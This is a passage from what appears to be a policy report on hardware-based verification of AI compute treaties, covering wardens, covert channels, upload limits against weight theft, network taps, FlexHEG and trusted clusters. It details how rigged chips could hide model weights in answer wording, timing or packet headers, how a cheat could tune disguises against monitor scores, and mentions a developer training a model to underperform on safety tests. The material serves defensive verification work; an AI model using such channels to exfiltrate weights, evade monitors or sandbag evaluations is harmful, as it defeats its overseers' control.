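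The last defense is an active warden, a device that intercepts messages and rewrites them. The name comes from a puzzle by Simmons, in which two prisoners plan an escape in letters that the warden reads. An American censor used the same method during the Second World War, changing a telegram from "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in case the wording was a code. The reply asked whether father was dead or deceased, which suggests that it was.

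A warden can't change the contents of a signed report without invalidating the signature. It can remove hidden messages only from what surrounds the report, such as the network packets that carry it and the time it is sent. The report itself still needs a fixed format and a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature for each report.

### A gateway for all of a cluster's traffic

Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway that combines several of these defenses and handles everything entering or leaving a data center. The gateway sits between the point where the site decrypts incoming traffic and the internal network that leads to the chips.

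The gateway has to stop the inspected state from smuggling out results and the inspecting state from learning secrets. The two states don't need a processor that both trust, because each can use optical splitters to watch what the other's equipment sends. A splitter is a passive piece of glass that divides the light in a fiber and sends a copy down another, and it has no software that anyone could rig.

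A packet, the small unit in which networks carry data, goes through these steps on its way out:

1. Before it arrives, a device from each state has helped to make a long list of joint random numbers, which the gateway has to use in strict order.
2. The warden takes numbers from this list to overwrite the free choices in the packet's header, the part that tells the network how to handle it. These include port numbers, session identifiers and the number from which a connection starts counting its data. It sets all padding to zero, and it keeps a table so that replies still reach the right place.
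3. The warden holds the packet briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule.
4. A processor that the inspecting state relies on hashes the packet's contents, usually together with those of other packets.
5. Equipment that the inspected state controls sends the hashes to the inspecting state on a schedule of its own, so the processor can't signal through their timing. The inspected state gets a copy of every hash and checks it against its own records.

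The warden uses random numbers in step 2 because, with fixed ones, outsiders could predict where a connection starts counting and take it over. Removing the choices is worthwhile because the port number of an outgoing connection can alone hold about 15 hidden bits.

The hashes themselves can leak text if each one covers too little text. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in a month, one specialized chip could guess any message of up to three word fragments from its hash. If the message is ordinary, meaningful text, the chip could guess almost seven fragments. They suggest putting at least ten fragments in each message or hashing many packets together.

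Their estimates of what could still get out assume a site with 200,000 chips that does nothing but answer users:

| Remaining channel | Estimated capacity | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of packets sent in each 10-millisecond window | Up to 19 bits per window, or 1,900 bits a second | Fix the number for each connection |
| Wording of the model's answers | 0.1 bits per word fragment, or 40 million bits a second | Make the model's calculations exactly repeatable |
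| Faked hardware failures | 13 bits each, or about 1,000 bits a day | Look for suspicious failure rates, or add fake failures at random |

The order in which packets from different connections leave could carry far more than their number, so the warden also fixes the order.

The wording of the answers is by far the largest remaining channel. A protected facility can check an answer by rerunning the model, but rounding differences between chips make small deviations normal, and a cheat can hide data in those the check tolerates. In the worst case, a cheat could smuggle a trillion-weight model out of the site in under three days. Recent work suggests that developers can remove nearly all of this variation with little loss of speed. But the site would have to record exactly how it batched and ran each request, which would make its usage logs more revealing.

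These figures are for an inspected state that smuggles out its own results, but they also give an idea of how quickly a spy could steal data. Suppose the inspecting state had rigged the chips, and its agent, a customer, received one in every 10,000 answers. At the same rate per word fragment, the agent would collect 4,000 bits a second. Stealing the whole model would take about 63 years, but stealing a 256-bit key would take less than a tenth of a second.

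Cankaya and colleagues consider it "likely futile" to try to stop every bit from leaking, because very slow covert channels favor the attacker. They can accept this because nearly all useful results of a large computation are too big for such a channel, and they want other checks to catch the hidden computing. That standard is reasonable for catching a cheat, but it is less reassuring to a state that wants to hide whether a site does military work, because one bit is enough to reveal that.

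The gateway is still only a design. A software simulation ran at about 39 million bits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 billion. But other engineers have built wardens that fast. The designers expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The gateway can't stop data that leaves by another route, such as a hidden radio, the power line or changes in heat.

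### Reports that the inspected state can't read

The two states also have to decide whether reports should be encrypted on the chip. If a report crosses the internet in plain text, anyone who taps the line can learn how many chips a site has and what software they run. Encryption keeps this from outsiders. But if only the inspecting state has the key, the inspected state can't tell whether a report contains a chip count or part of a model, because any well-encrypted message looks like random noise.

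Sandia met this problem when it worked on sensors for monitoring a ban on nuclear tests. Simmons insists that the inspected state, which he calls the host, must be able to read each message and confirm that it contains only what the two sides agreed. If the sensor and the inspectors share one secret key, the host can't have it in advance, because the host could then forge messages. The host gets the key only after each message has been sent and has to trust the other side until then. If the message is long, a leak might do damage before the host finds it.

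Public-key cryptography removes the need for this temporary trust. The host gets a key that can decrypt the sensor's messages but can't create new ones, so it can read each message before forwarding it. The host gets the same protection if a chip sends its report in plain text with a digital signature.

The superpowers also dealt with encryption in the SALT II treaty of 1979. That dispute was about whether a state could encrypt the radio signals from its own missile tests to keep the other side from measuring the missiles' performance. The treaty banned such encryption wherever it impeded verification.

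For AI chips, signing the report before encrypting it can meet most of both sides' needs. The chip signs a readable report, and the site's own equipment checks that it follows the agreed format, then encrypts it for transmission. Outsiders can't read the encrypted report. The inspected state reads the whole report before it is encrypted, and the inspecting state can still verify the chip's signature after decrypting it.

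The inspected state could hold back a report that looks bad, but consecutive numbers on the reports would reveal the gap. A harder problem is that the inspecting state may have a legitimate reason to keep some results from the inspected state. If a cheating state could read a monitor's detection scores, it could use them to test disguises until one worked. The monitor could instead encrypt its detailed scores, store them on site, and send out only a readable pass or fail. If the two states later disagreed about a result, a protected facility could decrypt the scores.

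## Limiting how much information can leave

An inspected state that can't find every hidden circuit in its equipment can still control the line through which such a circuit would have to send data. Limiting the line's speed protects a secret even from malicious equipment if the secret would be worthless by the time it got through. Gloria Z points out that a network cable's capacity physically limits how much a thief can steal through it, even if someone has broken the site's security rules.

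### An upper limit on leakage

The formula for the size of a hidden message also gives the most a report can reveal, including its honest content. If the receiver can tell *N* possible outcomes apart, counting differences in timing, the report leaks at most log₂ *N* bits. A plain pass or fail has two outcomes and leaks at most one bit. If the device can also choose among 1,000 distinguishable moments to send it, there are 2,000 outcomes, which can carry about 11 bits. Silence is also an outcome, so a receiver that might get a pass, a fail or nothing can learn about 1.6 bits. The two states can reduce this to one bit by fixing the time of the report and treating a missing report as a fail.

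The formula counts possible outcomes, so a long report doesn't necessarily leak more than a short one. A 3,000-bit signature adds nothing to the leak if each report has only one valid signature and the site checks the signature before sending the report.

A series of *k* pass-or-fail answers has 2^*k* possible combinations, so it leaks at most *k* bits. The answers multiply the rival's chance of guessing a secret by at most 2^*k*, because the rival can prepare one best guess for each combination. Ten answers raise the chance of guessing a random 256-bit key from one in 2²⁵⁶ to at most one in 2²⁴⁶, which is still negligible. After 256 answers, the rival could know the whole key.

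### How long a theft would take

A trillion weights of 8 bits each come to 8 × 10¹² bits. Dividing a secret's size by the speed of the line gives the shortest time in which an uncompressed copy could leave:

| Outgoing data | Weights of a trillion-weight model | A 10-kilobyte algorithm | A 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass or fail a day | 22 billion years | 219 years | 256 days |
| 1,000 bits a second | 254 years | 80 seconds | A quarter of a second |
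| 1 million bits a second | 93 days | Less than a tenth of a second | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| 100 bits a second from each of 100,000 chips | 9 days | Less than a hundredth of a second | Less than a ten-thousandth of a second |

A line of 1,000 bits a second therefore protects the weights very well, but hardly protects an algorithm or a key at all.

The last row shows why the limit has to cover the whole fleet, not just each chip. At 100 bits a second, one chip would need about 2,500 years to send the weights, but 100,000 chips each sending a different part would finish in about nine days. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which 10,000 servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights, possibly before anyone can react. It also notes that a model stolen over years may no longer be valuable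 by the end.

The owner can use this to set a budget. Suppose a model will be worth stealing for two years, and the owner is willing to let at most 1 percent of its bits leave in that time. The budget is then about 1,270 bits a second for the entire fleet. But Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that thieves willing to retrain a stolen model can compress its weights 16 to 100 times, so 1 percent of the original bits could hold a complete copy.

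A budget of 0.01 percent would be safer. It allows about 13 bits a second, or 1.1 million bits a day. With 100,000 chips, that is 11 bits per chip per day, too few for each chip to send its own signed report. Instead, a server on the site would have to check the chips' reports and send out a summary. The budget also has to include usage logs, location replies and license requests, because a rigged chip could leak data through any of them.

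### What a limit on volume misses

A thief may need only part of a model. Suppose a company made its secret model by adding a billion new weights to a model that anyone can download. The new weights come to 8 × 10⁹ bits, which could leave in a little over two hours at a million bits a second.

The company can make slow thefts harder by rearranging the model. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 proposal from the AI safety group Redwood Research, points out that a site can shuffle a model's artificial neurons without changing its answers. If the site does this every week, parts stolen in different weeks won't fit together unless the thief undoes the shuffling, but this doesn't help against a theft that takes two hours.

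A device can also store a secret and send it later. If inspectors take home a monitor with a terabyte of memory for repair, a whole model could leave inside it without using the line. The inspected state should therefore insist on monitors with little memory and destroy old ones on its own territory. Unused allowance should also expire, because at 13 bits a second it adds up to about 4 megabytes in a month, a large part of a developer's training code.

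Replacing keys frequently protects them better than limiting the output rate does. If the only output is one pass-or-fail result a day and the site replaces its keys every month, a thief can get at most about 31 bits of a key while it is in use. The thief could still collect the rest later and use the full key to read old messages, unless the site erases each key when it replaces it.

Repeated tests are dangerous because a rival can choose each question after seeing the previous answers, as in the earlier example of the approved firmware list. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested how much a small AI model could learn this way from a larger one. Anthropic's Claude Haiku tried a problem, asked the larger Claude Opus ten yes-or-no questions about its solution, and revised its answer. Of the problems that Haiku had first failed but a larger model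 had solved, Haiku then solved 23 to 72 percent on the easier benchmarks and 7 to 38 percent on the harder ones.

Much of this improvement came from giving Haiku more time to think. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Haiku fixed 23 percent of its failures with Opus's answers and 19 percent when it answered its own questions. On geometry problems, it fixed 37 percent with Opus's answers and 28 percent with its own. The ten bits therefore helped less than a reader would conclude from the headline figures, although they did help on most of the benchmarks. A treaty should fix the wording of the tests and the total number of answers in advance, so that nobody can steer the tests toward a secret.

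A rival may also be able to copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training another model to imitate its answers. Brown and colleagues note that such copies usually perform much worse than the original. A limit based on the size of the weights doesn't prevent this copying, because the answers are far smaller than the weights. It also doesn't stop a thief who takes over the site from using the model there, which Redwood Research lists as a remaining danger.

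### Wires, couriers and delays

A speed limit in a device's software is useless if the device itself can't be trusted. An ordinary cable can carry far more data than the device is supposed to send, so the inspected state needs to put its own simple equipment on the line. This equipment could read the incoming signal at a fixed, slow rate and pass on only what it has read. At 1,200 bits a second, the speed of an old serial line, it would take 211 years to send out the weights.

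The owner can check the limit with several separate meters. Redwood Research suggests splitting the signal in the outgoing fiber and sending a copy to each meter, with some meters made differently from ordinary hardware to avoid shared back doors. The meters need no internet connection, because staff can read the totals on an attached screen.

A one-way link has only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. An outward link lets reports leave but can't carry a shutdown command in, while an inward link can deliver software updates without giving the chips a way to send anything out. Attestation needs traffic in both directions, but two one-way links can carry it, and the owner can set a different speed for each. The sender gets no confirmation that a report has arrived, so it has to send several identical copies of each one.

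At an air-gapped site, people carry data in and out, which can be less safe than a slow network connection. A one-terabyte drive can hold a trillion-weight model, and a courier who takes out one such drive every month moves an average of 3 million bits a second. Paper is much safer, because a printed page holds only about 24,000 bits and an official can read it before it leaves. But a 10-kilobyte algorithm would still fit on four pages.

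Staff could also smuggle out a memory stick. Redwood Research's design includes a single entrance, thick concrete walls, a metal shield against radio signals, and searches of everyone who leaves.

Delaying each report gives the inspected state time to read it and block anything outside the agreed format. A three-day delay would matter little to an inspecting state looking for a training run that takes weeks. To stop the inspected state from withholding unfavorable reports indefinitely, the treaty could count any report that misses a deadline as a fail.

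Reviewing the content of outgoing data can reduce the leak further than the bit count suggests. Baker and colleagues point out that a state that knows which tests the inspectors will run can predict some of the results and check them against what is about to leave. The operators of an honest site expect a pass every time, so a rigged monitor can send a hidden message through these results only by failing the site, which the operators will notice. Even a single false fail can still carry information. If it could fall on any day of the year, its date alone can carry about 8.5 bits.

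### How AI developers protect their weights

Developers have begun to use the size of their models as a defense. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit the flow of data out of the systems that hold the weights. Security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests a theft. Anthropic expects the limits eventually to become so low that a thief would struggle to get the weights out undetected, even after breaking into much of its network. To set the limits, the company also had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

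Anthropic designed these controls mainly to stop skilled attackers who don't work for a government. An inspected state faces a harder problem because its opponent is another state, which may have had help from the chip's maker.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets requirements for defending AI systems against top-priority operations by the most capable attackers. It requires the weights to be kept in isolated enclosures on a network with no outside connection, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave each enclosure. The limit is supposed to hold even if nobody notices the theft. Transfers that exceed it must go on encrypted physical media. The standard assumes that a model is much larger than the output its users need, and calls for other controls where this isn't true.

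That condition is hard to meet at a site that serves millions of customers. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026) explains that a company can't set its limit below the amount of data it has to send its customers. A very slow line for verification reports therefore doesn't protect the weights if a rigged chip can hide them in the answers customers receive.

Suppose a company sends out 200 gigabytes of text a day. A thief who controlled all of it could remove a one-terabyte model in five days. Redwood Research proposes placing a weaker, less secret model on both sides of the limit. The strong model's answers can then cross in a compressed form that records only how they differ from the weaker model's predictions. In 2026 experiments, Rinberg and colleagues reduced answers to about 3 percent of their original size by having the model rewrite them more briefly before compression.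 At that rate the company would send 6 gigabytes a day and the theft would take about five and a half months, but customers would have to accept shorter answers.

Checking the model's answers slows a thief further. In the 2025 study by Rinberg and colleagues, a separate server regenerates a random sample of answers with the original random settings and flags any that differ too much. Hidden data has to fit into the small differences that rounding errors cause. For a model with 30 billion weights, hidden data could use less than 0.5 percent of the text's capacity. If a site's daily traffic equals the size of its model, the minimum time for a theft rises from about one day to more than 200 days. The result holds only if thieves have no other way to get data out and can't predict which answers the server will check.

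In 2024, Redwood Research estimated about a 25 percent chance that upload limits would cheaply stop every theft short of a physical break-in, and a 60 percent chance that they would be worth substantial effort as one defense among several. Anthropic adopted such controls a year later, which supports the more modest expectation.

### What the inspectors lose

A decision about compliance needs very little data. If a state has 200 sites and inspectors check four rules at each one every week, the pass-or-fail results come to 800 bits, about as much as 100 letters of text. The two states could combine the results into one weekly answer for the whole country, but if that answer was a fail, the inspectors wouldn't know where to look.

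The larger problem is that inspectors can't tell from a bare "fail" whether the cause was a secret training run, a broken sensor or a missing file. Suppose they run one test a week at each of 200 sites, and each site has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking the rules in any given week. The test catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly fails 1 percent of compliant sites. The inspectors will get about two fails a week, and only about one in 12 will be a real violation.

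Verifiers who treat every alarm as a violation will mostly accuse honest sites, but if they ignore alarms, a cheat can hide among the false ones. They also have no evidence to show allies deciding whether to impose sanctions, and they can't learn from a new method of cheating to improve the test.

Baker and colleagues describe options between a single yes or no and unlimited access. Human auditors could receive a fixed amount of extra information, such as which parts of a declaration need a closer look, and use it to design further tests. AI agents could do the same work inside a protected facility, where the owner can erase their memory afterward. Both states would have to trust the same agent, and its final verdict would still need a length limit.

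### Disclosing more after an alarm

A treaty can keep routine reports very short and allow more disclosure only when a test fails. The steps below follow the order that Baker and colleagues propose, with example limits for each:

| Step | What happens | Most that the inspecting state can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Routine report | The site passes or fails | 1 bit |
| Clarification | The monitor releases one of 16 agreed reasons, and the site replies in writing | 4 bits, plus whatever the site chooses to write |
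| Focused investigation | Inspectors run 100 extra tests at the same site | 100 bits |
| Longer result | A protected facility examines the records and writes a one-kilobyte report | 8,000 bits |
| Direct access | The site's own experts examine the files, followed if necessary by inspectors | Everything in the files they see |

Most false alarms should end at clarification, since engineers can check for ordinary causes such as a broken sensor. Baker and colleagues cite arms control research that recommends a standing commission of experts from both sides to handle such questions. If its members already know one another, an odd reading is less likely to become a diplomatic crisis.

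The longer result puts small secrets at risk, because 8,000 bits can describe an algorithm's central idea. The inspected state should be able to read that result and object to particular sentences before it leaves. A neutral expert could decide whether an objection protects a trade secret or hides a violation.

Direct access starts with the inspected state's employees because many of them already know the files. They can confirm an innocent explanation without revealing anything new, or tell the inspectors it is false. Letting the inspectors read the code themselves gives up the confidentiality the system was meant to protect, so it should require strong evidence from earlier steps.

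An inspecting state could exploit this procedure by rigging its monitors to raise false alarms, each of which would entitle it to learn more. A quota of five longer results a year would limit the information that could leave this way to 40,000 bits a year, half the size of the 10-kilobyte algorithm. The treaty could also give the inspected state one extra investigation of its rival for every false alarm.

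In extreme cases, Baker and colleagues would let the inspecting state demand that suspect clusters shut down while the investigation continues. A shutdown reveals almost nothing about the workload, but the owner loses the use of its chips, possibly because of a broken sensor. The treaty should therefore set a short time limit, after which the chips restart unless both states, or a neutral body, agree to extend the shutdown.

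## Moving verification off the chip: network taps, sealed servers and shared clusters

Limiting outgoing data reduces the damage a rigged chip can do, but the inspected state still doesn't know what is inside the chip. Many designers would therefore leave the AI chip unchanged and put verification in separate devices simple enough for both states to examine.

Baker and colleagues explain why the AI chip is a bad place for these functions. The same chip has to do the customer's work and check it, so extra security can slow the chip or delay its release, and speed is its main selling point. If the chips' circuits turn out to be flawed, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, while a small monitoring device is cheap to replace.

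Even simple electronics are hard to trust. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how researchers hid a malicious function in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon. They added no circuitry, so even an electron microscope would probably miss it. Arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics for nuclear inspections that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) recommends layering several checks on a chip's design and production.

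Baker and colleagues want both states to vet devices thoroughly enough that both can rely on them, but Cankaya thinks researchers should mostly stop trying to build such chips. Under Cankaya's plan, each state would use its own processors and check the output of the other's. Both would have to examine only parts that contain no logic, such as two glass fibers fused together to split a beam of light. This looks like the safer plan for the next few years, because a laboratory can check fused glass with a microscope.

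### Where network taps sit and what they copy

A network tap copies or samples the data passing through a cable. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, compares three places to put one:

| Place | What passes through | Estimated cost, as a share of the data center's |
|---|---|---|
| Between the building and the outside world | Users' questions, the model's answers, engineers' commands | About 0.01% or less |
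| Between the chips and the storage | Model weights, training data, saved copies of unfinished models | 0.3 to 0.5% |
| Between the chips | Intermediate results, such as the corrections to the weights during training | 0.2 to 1.5% |

Taps at the edge of the site are cheap because answers to users contain little data. Cankaya estimates that 256 H100s serving customers send out less than a gigabit a second, which one ordinary network card can handle. For a site with 200,000 chips, Cankaya put the cost of parts at $885,000, even after allowing for 100 times the expected traffic.

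Traffic inside the building is far heavier. A tap that copied 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so taps there would record only random samples. In one of Cankaya's designs, splitters on 256 fibers lead to an optical switch, which connects one fiber at a time to a recorder. Even a recorder that captures only a ten-thousandth of the traffic can catch a secret training run, because the intermediate results of each calculation are practically unique and the operator can't predict which fiber the switch will connect.

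Copper cables are a serious gap in network tapping, because electrical signals can't be split the way light can in glass. Copper connects all 72 chips in Nvidia's NVL72 racks. Tapping copper would need new hardware, probably with the manufacturers' help, and Cankaya expects it to take at least a year before production could start. A planned 576-chip system might be able to train a model as large as the leading ones of early 2026 without sending any data through an optical tap.

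### Comparing samples with declared work

Baker and colleagues outline how inspectors could use the samples:

1. The inspected state declares its jobs, including the code, models and data.
2. The taps record random samples of the traffic, including the small programs that tell each chip what to calculate.
3. On machines that both states have secured, the inspecting state reruns some of these programs to confirm that their instructions do what they are supposed to do.
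4. It then checks whether the samples fit the declared jobs. It can either work out what traffic the declared code should produce, or try to reconstruct the code from the traffic.

Nobody has solved the fourth step yet. A poor solution would also be a problem for honest states, because they would have to explain mismatches they didn't cause. Cankaya mentions cosmic rays as one possible source of such mismatches, since they can flip a bit in a computer's memory.

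Network taps also work only on traffic that somebody can read, so the site has to leave the tapped links unencrypted or share the keys. According to Cankaya's study of taps, most makers of AI chips, including Google, Amazon and AMD, don't encrypt the links between chips, but Nvidia is moving toward encrypting all of its links. An operator that holds the keys can give them to a protected facility after a session ends, but with confidential computing the operator never has them.

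Baker and colleagues suggest leaving confidential computing off in normal operation. The inspected state would then give up a defense against thieves to make inspection possible. The SL5 security standard also has requirements for encrypting network traffic that might conflict with verification. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that participants at a verification workshop discussed ways around this possible conflict.

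### The tap as a place to steal from

A storage link that carries 400 gigabits a second can transfer a one-terabyte model in 20 seconds. A rigged tap on that link has access to the entire model, in readable form, every time the servers load it.

A tap is more dangerous if it keeps what it copies. Cankaya suggests having it do so for traffic between chips, because there is too much for the site to store. A ten-thousandth of the traffic among 256 chips is about 20 gigabits a second, or 216 terabytes a day. A tap that has almost no memory and sends out only hashes is much safer. The inspected state can copy the tap's output with its own splitter and recompute each hash, as in the gateway described earlier, but to do this the state has to keep the original data or be able to reproduce it exactly.

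A tap's potential for sabotage depends on its type. A passive splitter only diverts some of the light. An active tap receives all the traffic and retransmits it, so it could cut the site off or secretly alter training data and commands. Cankaya proposes that the inspected state put its own splitters before and after each active tap, which would expose any change but wouldn't prevent it. Even an accidental breakdown is expensive, since in Cankaya's example a unit of 256 chips earns $100,000 a day.

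### FlexHEG: a sealed box with a second processor

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would put the monitoring device much closer to the chip. The British research agency ARIA commissioned the design from Petrie and colleagues, who also proposed the license rules described earlier.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would seal each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could also read part of the chip's internal state. One enclosure could hold several AI chips. The second report in the series, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), also considers adapting the component that connects a server to the network.

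Guarantee processors can combine their findings by exchanging encrypted, signed messages. If 10,000 chips train a model together, each processor counts its own chip's operations, and together they sign one statement that the total stayed below the treaty's limit. The inspecting state learns much less from this statement than it would from the usage logs described earlier, because the statement leaves out the exact total, the model's size and how the developer divided up the work.

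The guarantee processor handles all of these secrets, so a hidden function in it could be as harmful as one in the AI chip. Its advantage is that engineers could make it standard and open, which no leading AI chip is. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source and the supply chain to be secured and monitored to the satisfaction of everyone involved.

How much power FlexHEG gives outsiders depends on its firmware. The firmware might only verify claims, or it might also block work that breaks a rule. The power to set those rules could belong to the chip's owner alone, to a group of states, or to something in between. The interval between the compulsory firmware updates would also be adjustable. Whoever controls that interval could shorten it during a crisis, so the inspected state should insist on a minimum that no update can change.

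If the enclosure detects tampering, it erases the secret keys. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues would keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. A false alarm could still trigger it. If a nearby explosion shook thousands of enclosures and set off their tamper sensors, the state could permanently lose its chips just when it needed them. A state that fears war should therefore refuse the fuses and agree in advance on how a chip with erased keys can get new ones.

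Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEG is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security. They also consider it very difficult to rule out, without exposing details of the training, that a developer deliberately trained a model to do badly on safety tests.

### Trusted clusters

Someone still has to check the samples and hashes from taps against the original data. Inspectors can do this in a trusted cluster, where they can also test models. Baker and colleagues propose dividing control of the cluster between the two states. The inspecting state would supply, guard and operate the machines, because it has to trust their results. The inspected state, or someone it trusts, would control the outer room. Staff there would check the wiring, block radio signals with a metal shield, supervise the operators and search everyone who leaves. Someone could bribe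 these staff, but the inspected state already takes that risk at its own data centers.

A model test could run like this:

1. The inspected state encrypts the model and brings it to the cluster on a disk.
2. Once its guards have sealed the outer room, it enters the key.
3. The machines decrypt the model, compare it with the commitment in the site's usage logs, and run the agreed tests.
4. The inspected state reads the verdict before it leaves the room, and checks that it has the agreed format and length.
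5. The disks and memory stay inside until the inspected state has wiped or destroyed them.

The encryption protects the model only while it is being moved into the facility. The inspecting state's machines need a readable copy to test the model, so its safety then depends on the facility's walls and guards.

Cankaya's working paper proposes three small clusters inside the inspected state's data center, perhaps a single rack each. Each state supplies one that it trusts, and a third party supplies the last. All three receive the same data, and a verdict leaves only if they agree. A rigged cluster can't send out a message by itself, but it can leak one bit by disagreeing on purpose, so the states need a limit on unexplained disagreements.

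This arrangement keeps secret data in the building, but every site needs its own guarded room. If each room had a 1 percent chance of a leak each year, a state with 50 sites would have about a 40 percent chance of at least one leak a year. A single shared cluster leaves fewer places to guard, but every site has to send its secrets there. Cankaya does not choose between the two.

A state may not have fast AI chips that it trusts to rerun a large model. Imitating an AI chip in software takes about 10,000 times as much computing, according to an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed. Cankaya would instead let a small trusted device manage a fast, untrusted chip. The device gives the chip the inputs and compares the chip's answer with the one the inspected state claims to have obtained. The chip never receives the claimed answer, so it can't fake a match. It could still store the weights,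 so it should never leave the room.

Nuclear inspectors have used the same principle. A system called CIVET analyzed radiation readings from a warhead on simple hardware that both sides could inspect, and showed only whether the warhead passed. But a cluster that runs whatever tests a treaty requires needs far more complicated software than a system that runs one fixed test on a warhead.

### The designs side by side

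The table draws mainly on Baker and colleagues, Petrie and colleagues, and Cankaya's cost estimates.

| | On-chip functions | Network taps | FlexHEG | Trusted clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets within reach | Everything on the chip | Everything on the tapped link | Everything entering or leaving the chip | Only the models and records brought in |
| Power to sabotage | High, if outsiders control firmware or licenses | Low for splitters, high for active taps | High, if outsiders set the rules | Very low, since the main site runs without them |
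| Fitting to existing sites | By firmware update, but insecure chips may need replacing | Easy at the edge, hard on copper links | Needs new enclosures and processors | Needs a guarded room, but no change to the chips |
| Precision | Potentially the highest | Limited, and blind to work inside a copper-linked rack | High, if the processor can interpret the traffic | High for what it examines, none for undeclared work |
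| Cost | Up to $120 billion to replace 4 million chips | About 0.01 to 1.5 percent of the data center's cost for each type of tap | An enclosure and a processor for each chip or small group | A few racks, plus guards |
| Readiness | On sale, but not secure against states | Parts on sale, treaty version untested | Research stage | Design stage, with nuclear precedents |

The best combination for an inspected state is probably passive or closely watched taps at the edge of the site and a trusted cluster on the state's own territory. Neither needs a shutdown function, and only a small sample of the state's secrets enters a machine that the other side supplied. However, verification is less precise for the inspecting state, and Baker and colleagues expect off-chip methods to work best where a treaty can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing.

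### What the inspected state has to check

Baker and colleagues recommend that both states use the same open-source tap design, keep it as simple as possible, and perhaps develop it together. If both sides install identical taps, a state that plants a hidden function in the design also exposes itself to that function.

Simplicity matters because people have to read the code. Linux has millions of lines, and researchers have found more than 1,000 security flaws in it in recent years. Some hypervisors, the programs that keep virtual machines apart, have only tens of thousands of lines. Cankaya cites an experimental device that checks a processor's results before releasing them. Its circuit description is 3,543 lines long.

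The inspected state's experts should also watch the devices being made and assembled, and then scan every device for anything added. Tearing down a random sample discourages large-scale rigging, but if one of 150 taps is rigged, destroying 15 of them finds it only 10 percent of the time. An enemy could swap a genuine tap for a rigged one on the way to the site, so guards from both states should travel with the shipment.

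Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) make factory sabotage harder. Engineers can set an FPGA's circuits after it is manufactured, so the manufacturer doesn't have to know what the chip will do. The German company Infodas uses an FPGA in a network card approved for NATO secrets, and its engineers set the circuits in a secure facility.

Firmware needs a separate check because malicious firmware can falsify reports about itself. Baker and colleagues suggest using a microscope to read the first startup program directly from the chip's memory. The two states could also together boot a simulated copy of the device and record the correct hashes, so neither would have to rely on the manufacturer's hashes.

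### What AI-written proofs can and can't settle

A formal proof can show that a program has a property for every input the proof's assumptions cover, which ordinary testing can't do. The work used to be extremely slow, and verifying seL4, a small operating system core, took 20 person-years. Baker and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that progress in AI could reduce the effort and let engineers verify more kinds of software.

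If AI can write the proofs, firmware checks should become much cheaper. Neither state would have to trust the AI, because each could check the proofs with its own software. Faster proofs would also help two rival governments approve urgent security fixes, which might otherwise take months.

The states still have to choose the right property to prove. A proof that a tap's firmware never crashes, for example, doesn't rule out that the firmware leaks a key through the order of its messages. An inspected state would want a proof that the tap's output contains nothing except the correct hashes, in a fixed order. Somebody also has to show that the firmware installed on the tap matches the code in the proof.

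Even a perfect proof about the firmware assumes that the chip carries out instructions as its manual describes. The chip with the altered silicon would break that assumption without any change to the code. Such a proof also normally doesn't cover power draw or radio signals, which can leak secrets. If proofs are easy to produce, the physical chip therefore becomes the main remaining problem, and states have another reason to check each device's output with a second device from a different factory.

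### Prototypes and funding

Engineers already use taps against people who want to hide something. The German stock exchange runs 60 FPGA-based devices that copy and time-stamp its network traffic, partly so that regulators can check the trading. A tap used to verify a treaty would also have to protect the traffic from the people who installed it. Cankaya and colleagues have so far tested their gateway only in software, but they expect the parts for a demonstration to cost less than the engineers' time. *Fides*, an anonymous open-source project, has also built a software version of a hashing tap.

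The hardware firm Amodo Design has gone further with a related idea, limiting the speed of the links between small groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart had analyzed such limits as a way to block large training runs while still letting chips answer users. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, a MIRI study, reports that Amodo built a prototype with programmable network cards in 2026, and that the limits affected training and inference differently in MIRI's own experiments. Enforcing a speed limit doesn't require reading any data, so it exposes few secrets, but it stops the owner from using its chips for large training runs that the treaty allows. Amodo is also studying network taps and has run early tests of wiping a computer's memory in a way that inspectors can verify.

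Money and staff are still limited. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* offered to fund a prototype that checks location by signal timing. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, call for a public research program with open results, perhaps modeled on DARPA, the US defense research agency. Oxford's *Hardware AI Governance Lab* (HAIGL) expects to release its first hardware design profile in late 2026 and hopes to support working demonstrations later.

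ARIA and the Oxford lab are British, and MIRI is American. A Chinese ministry might distrust a finished design from any of them, even if all the plans were published. For the two sides to develop the devices together, Chinese engineers would need to join well before a treaty is ready to sign.

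## How China, the United States and Nvidia have responded to tracking and shutdown features

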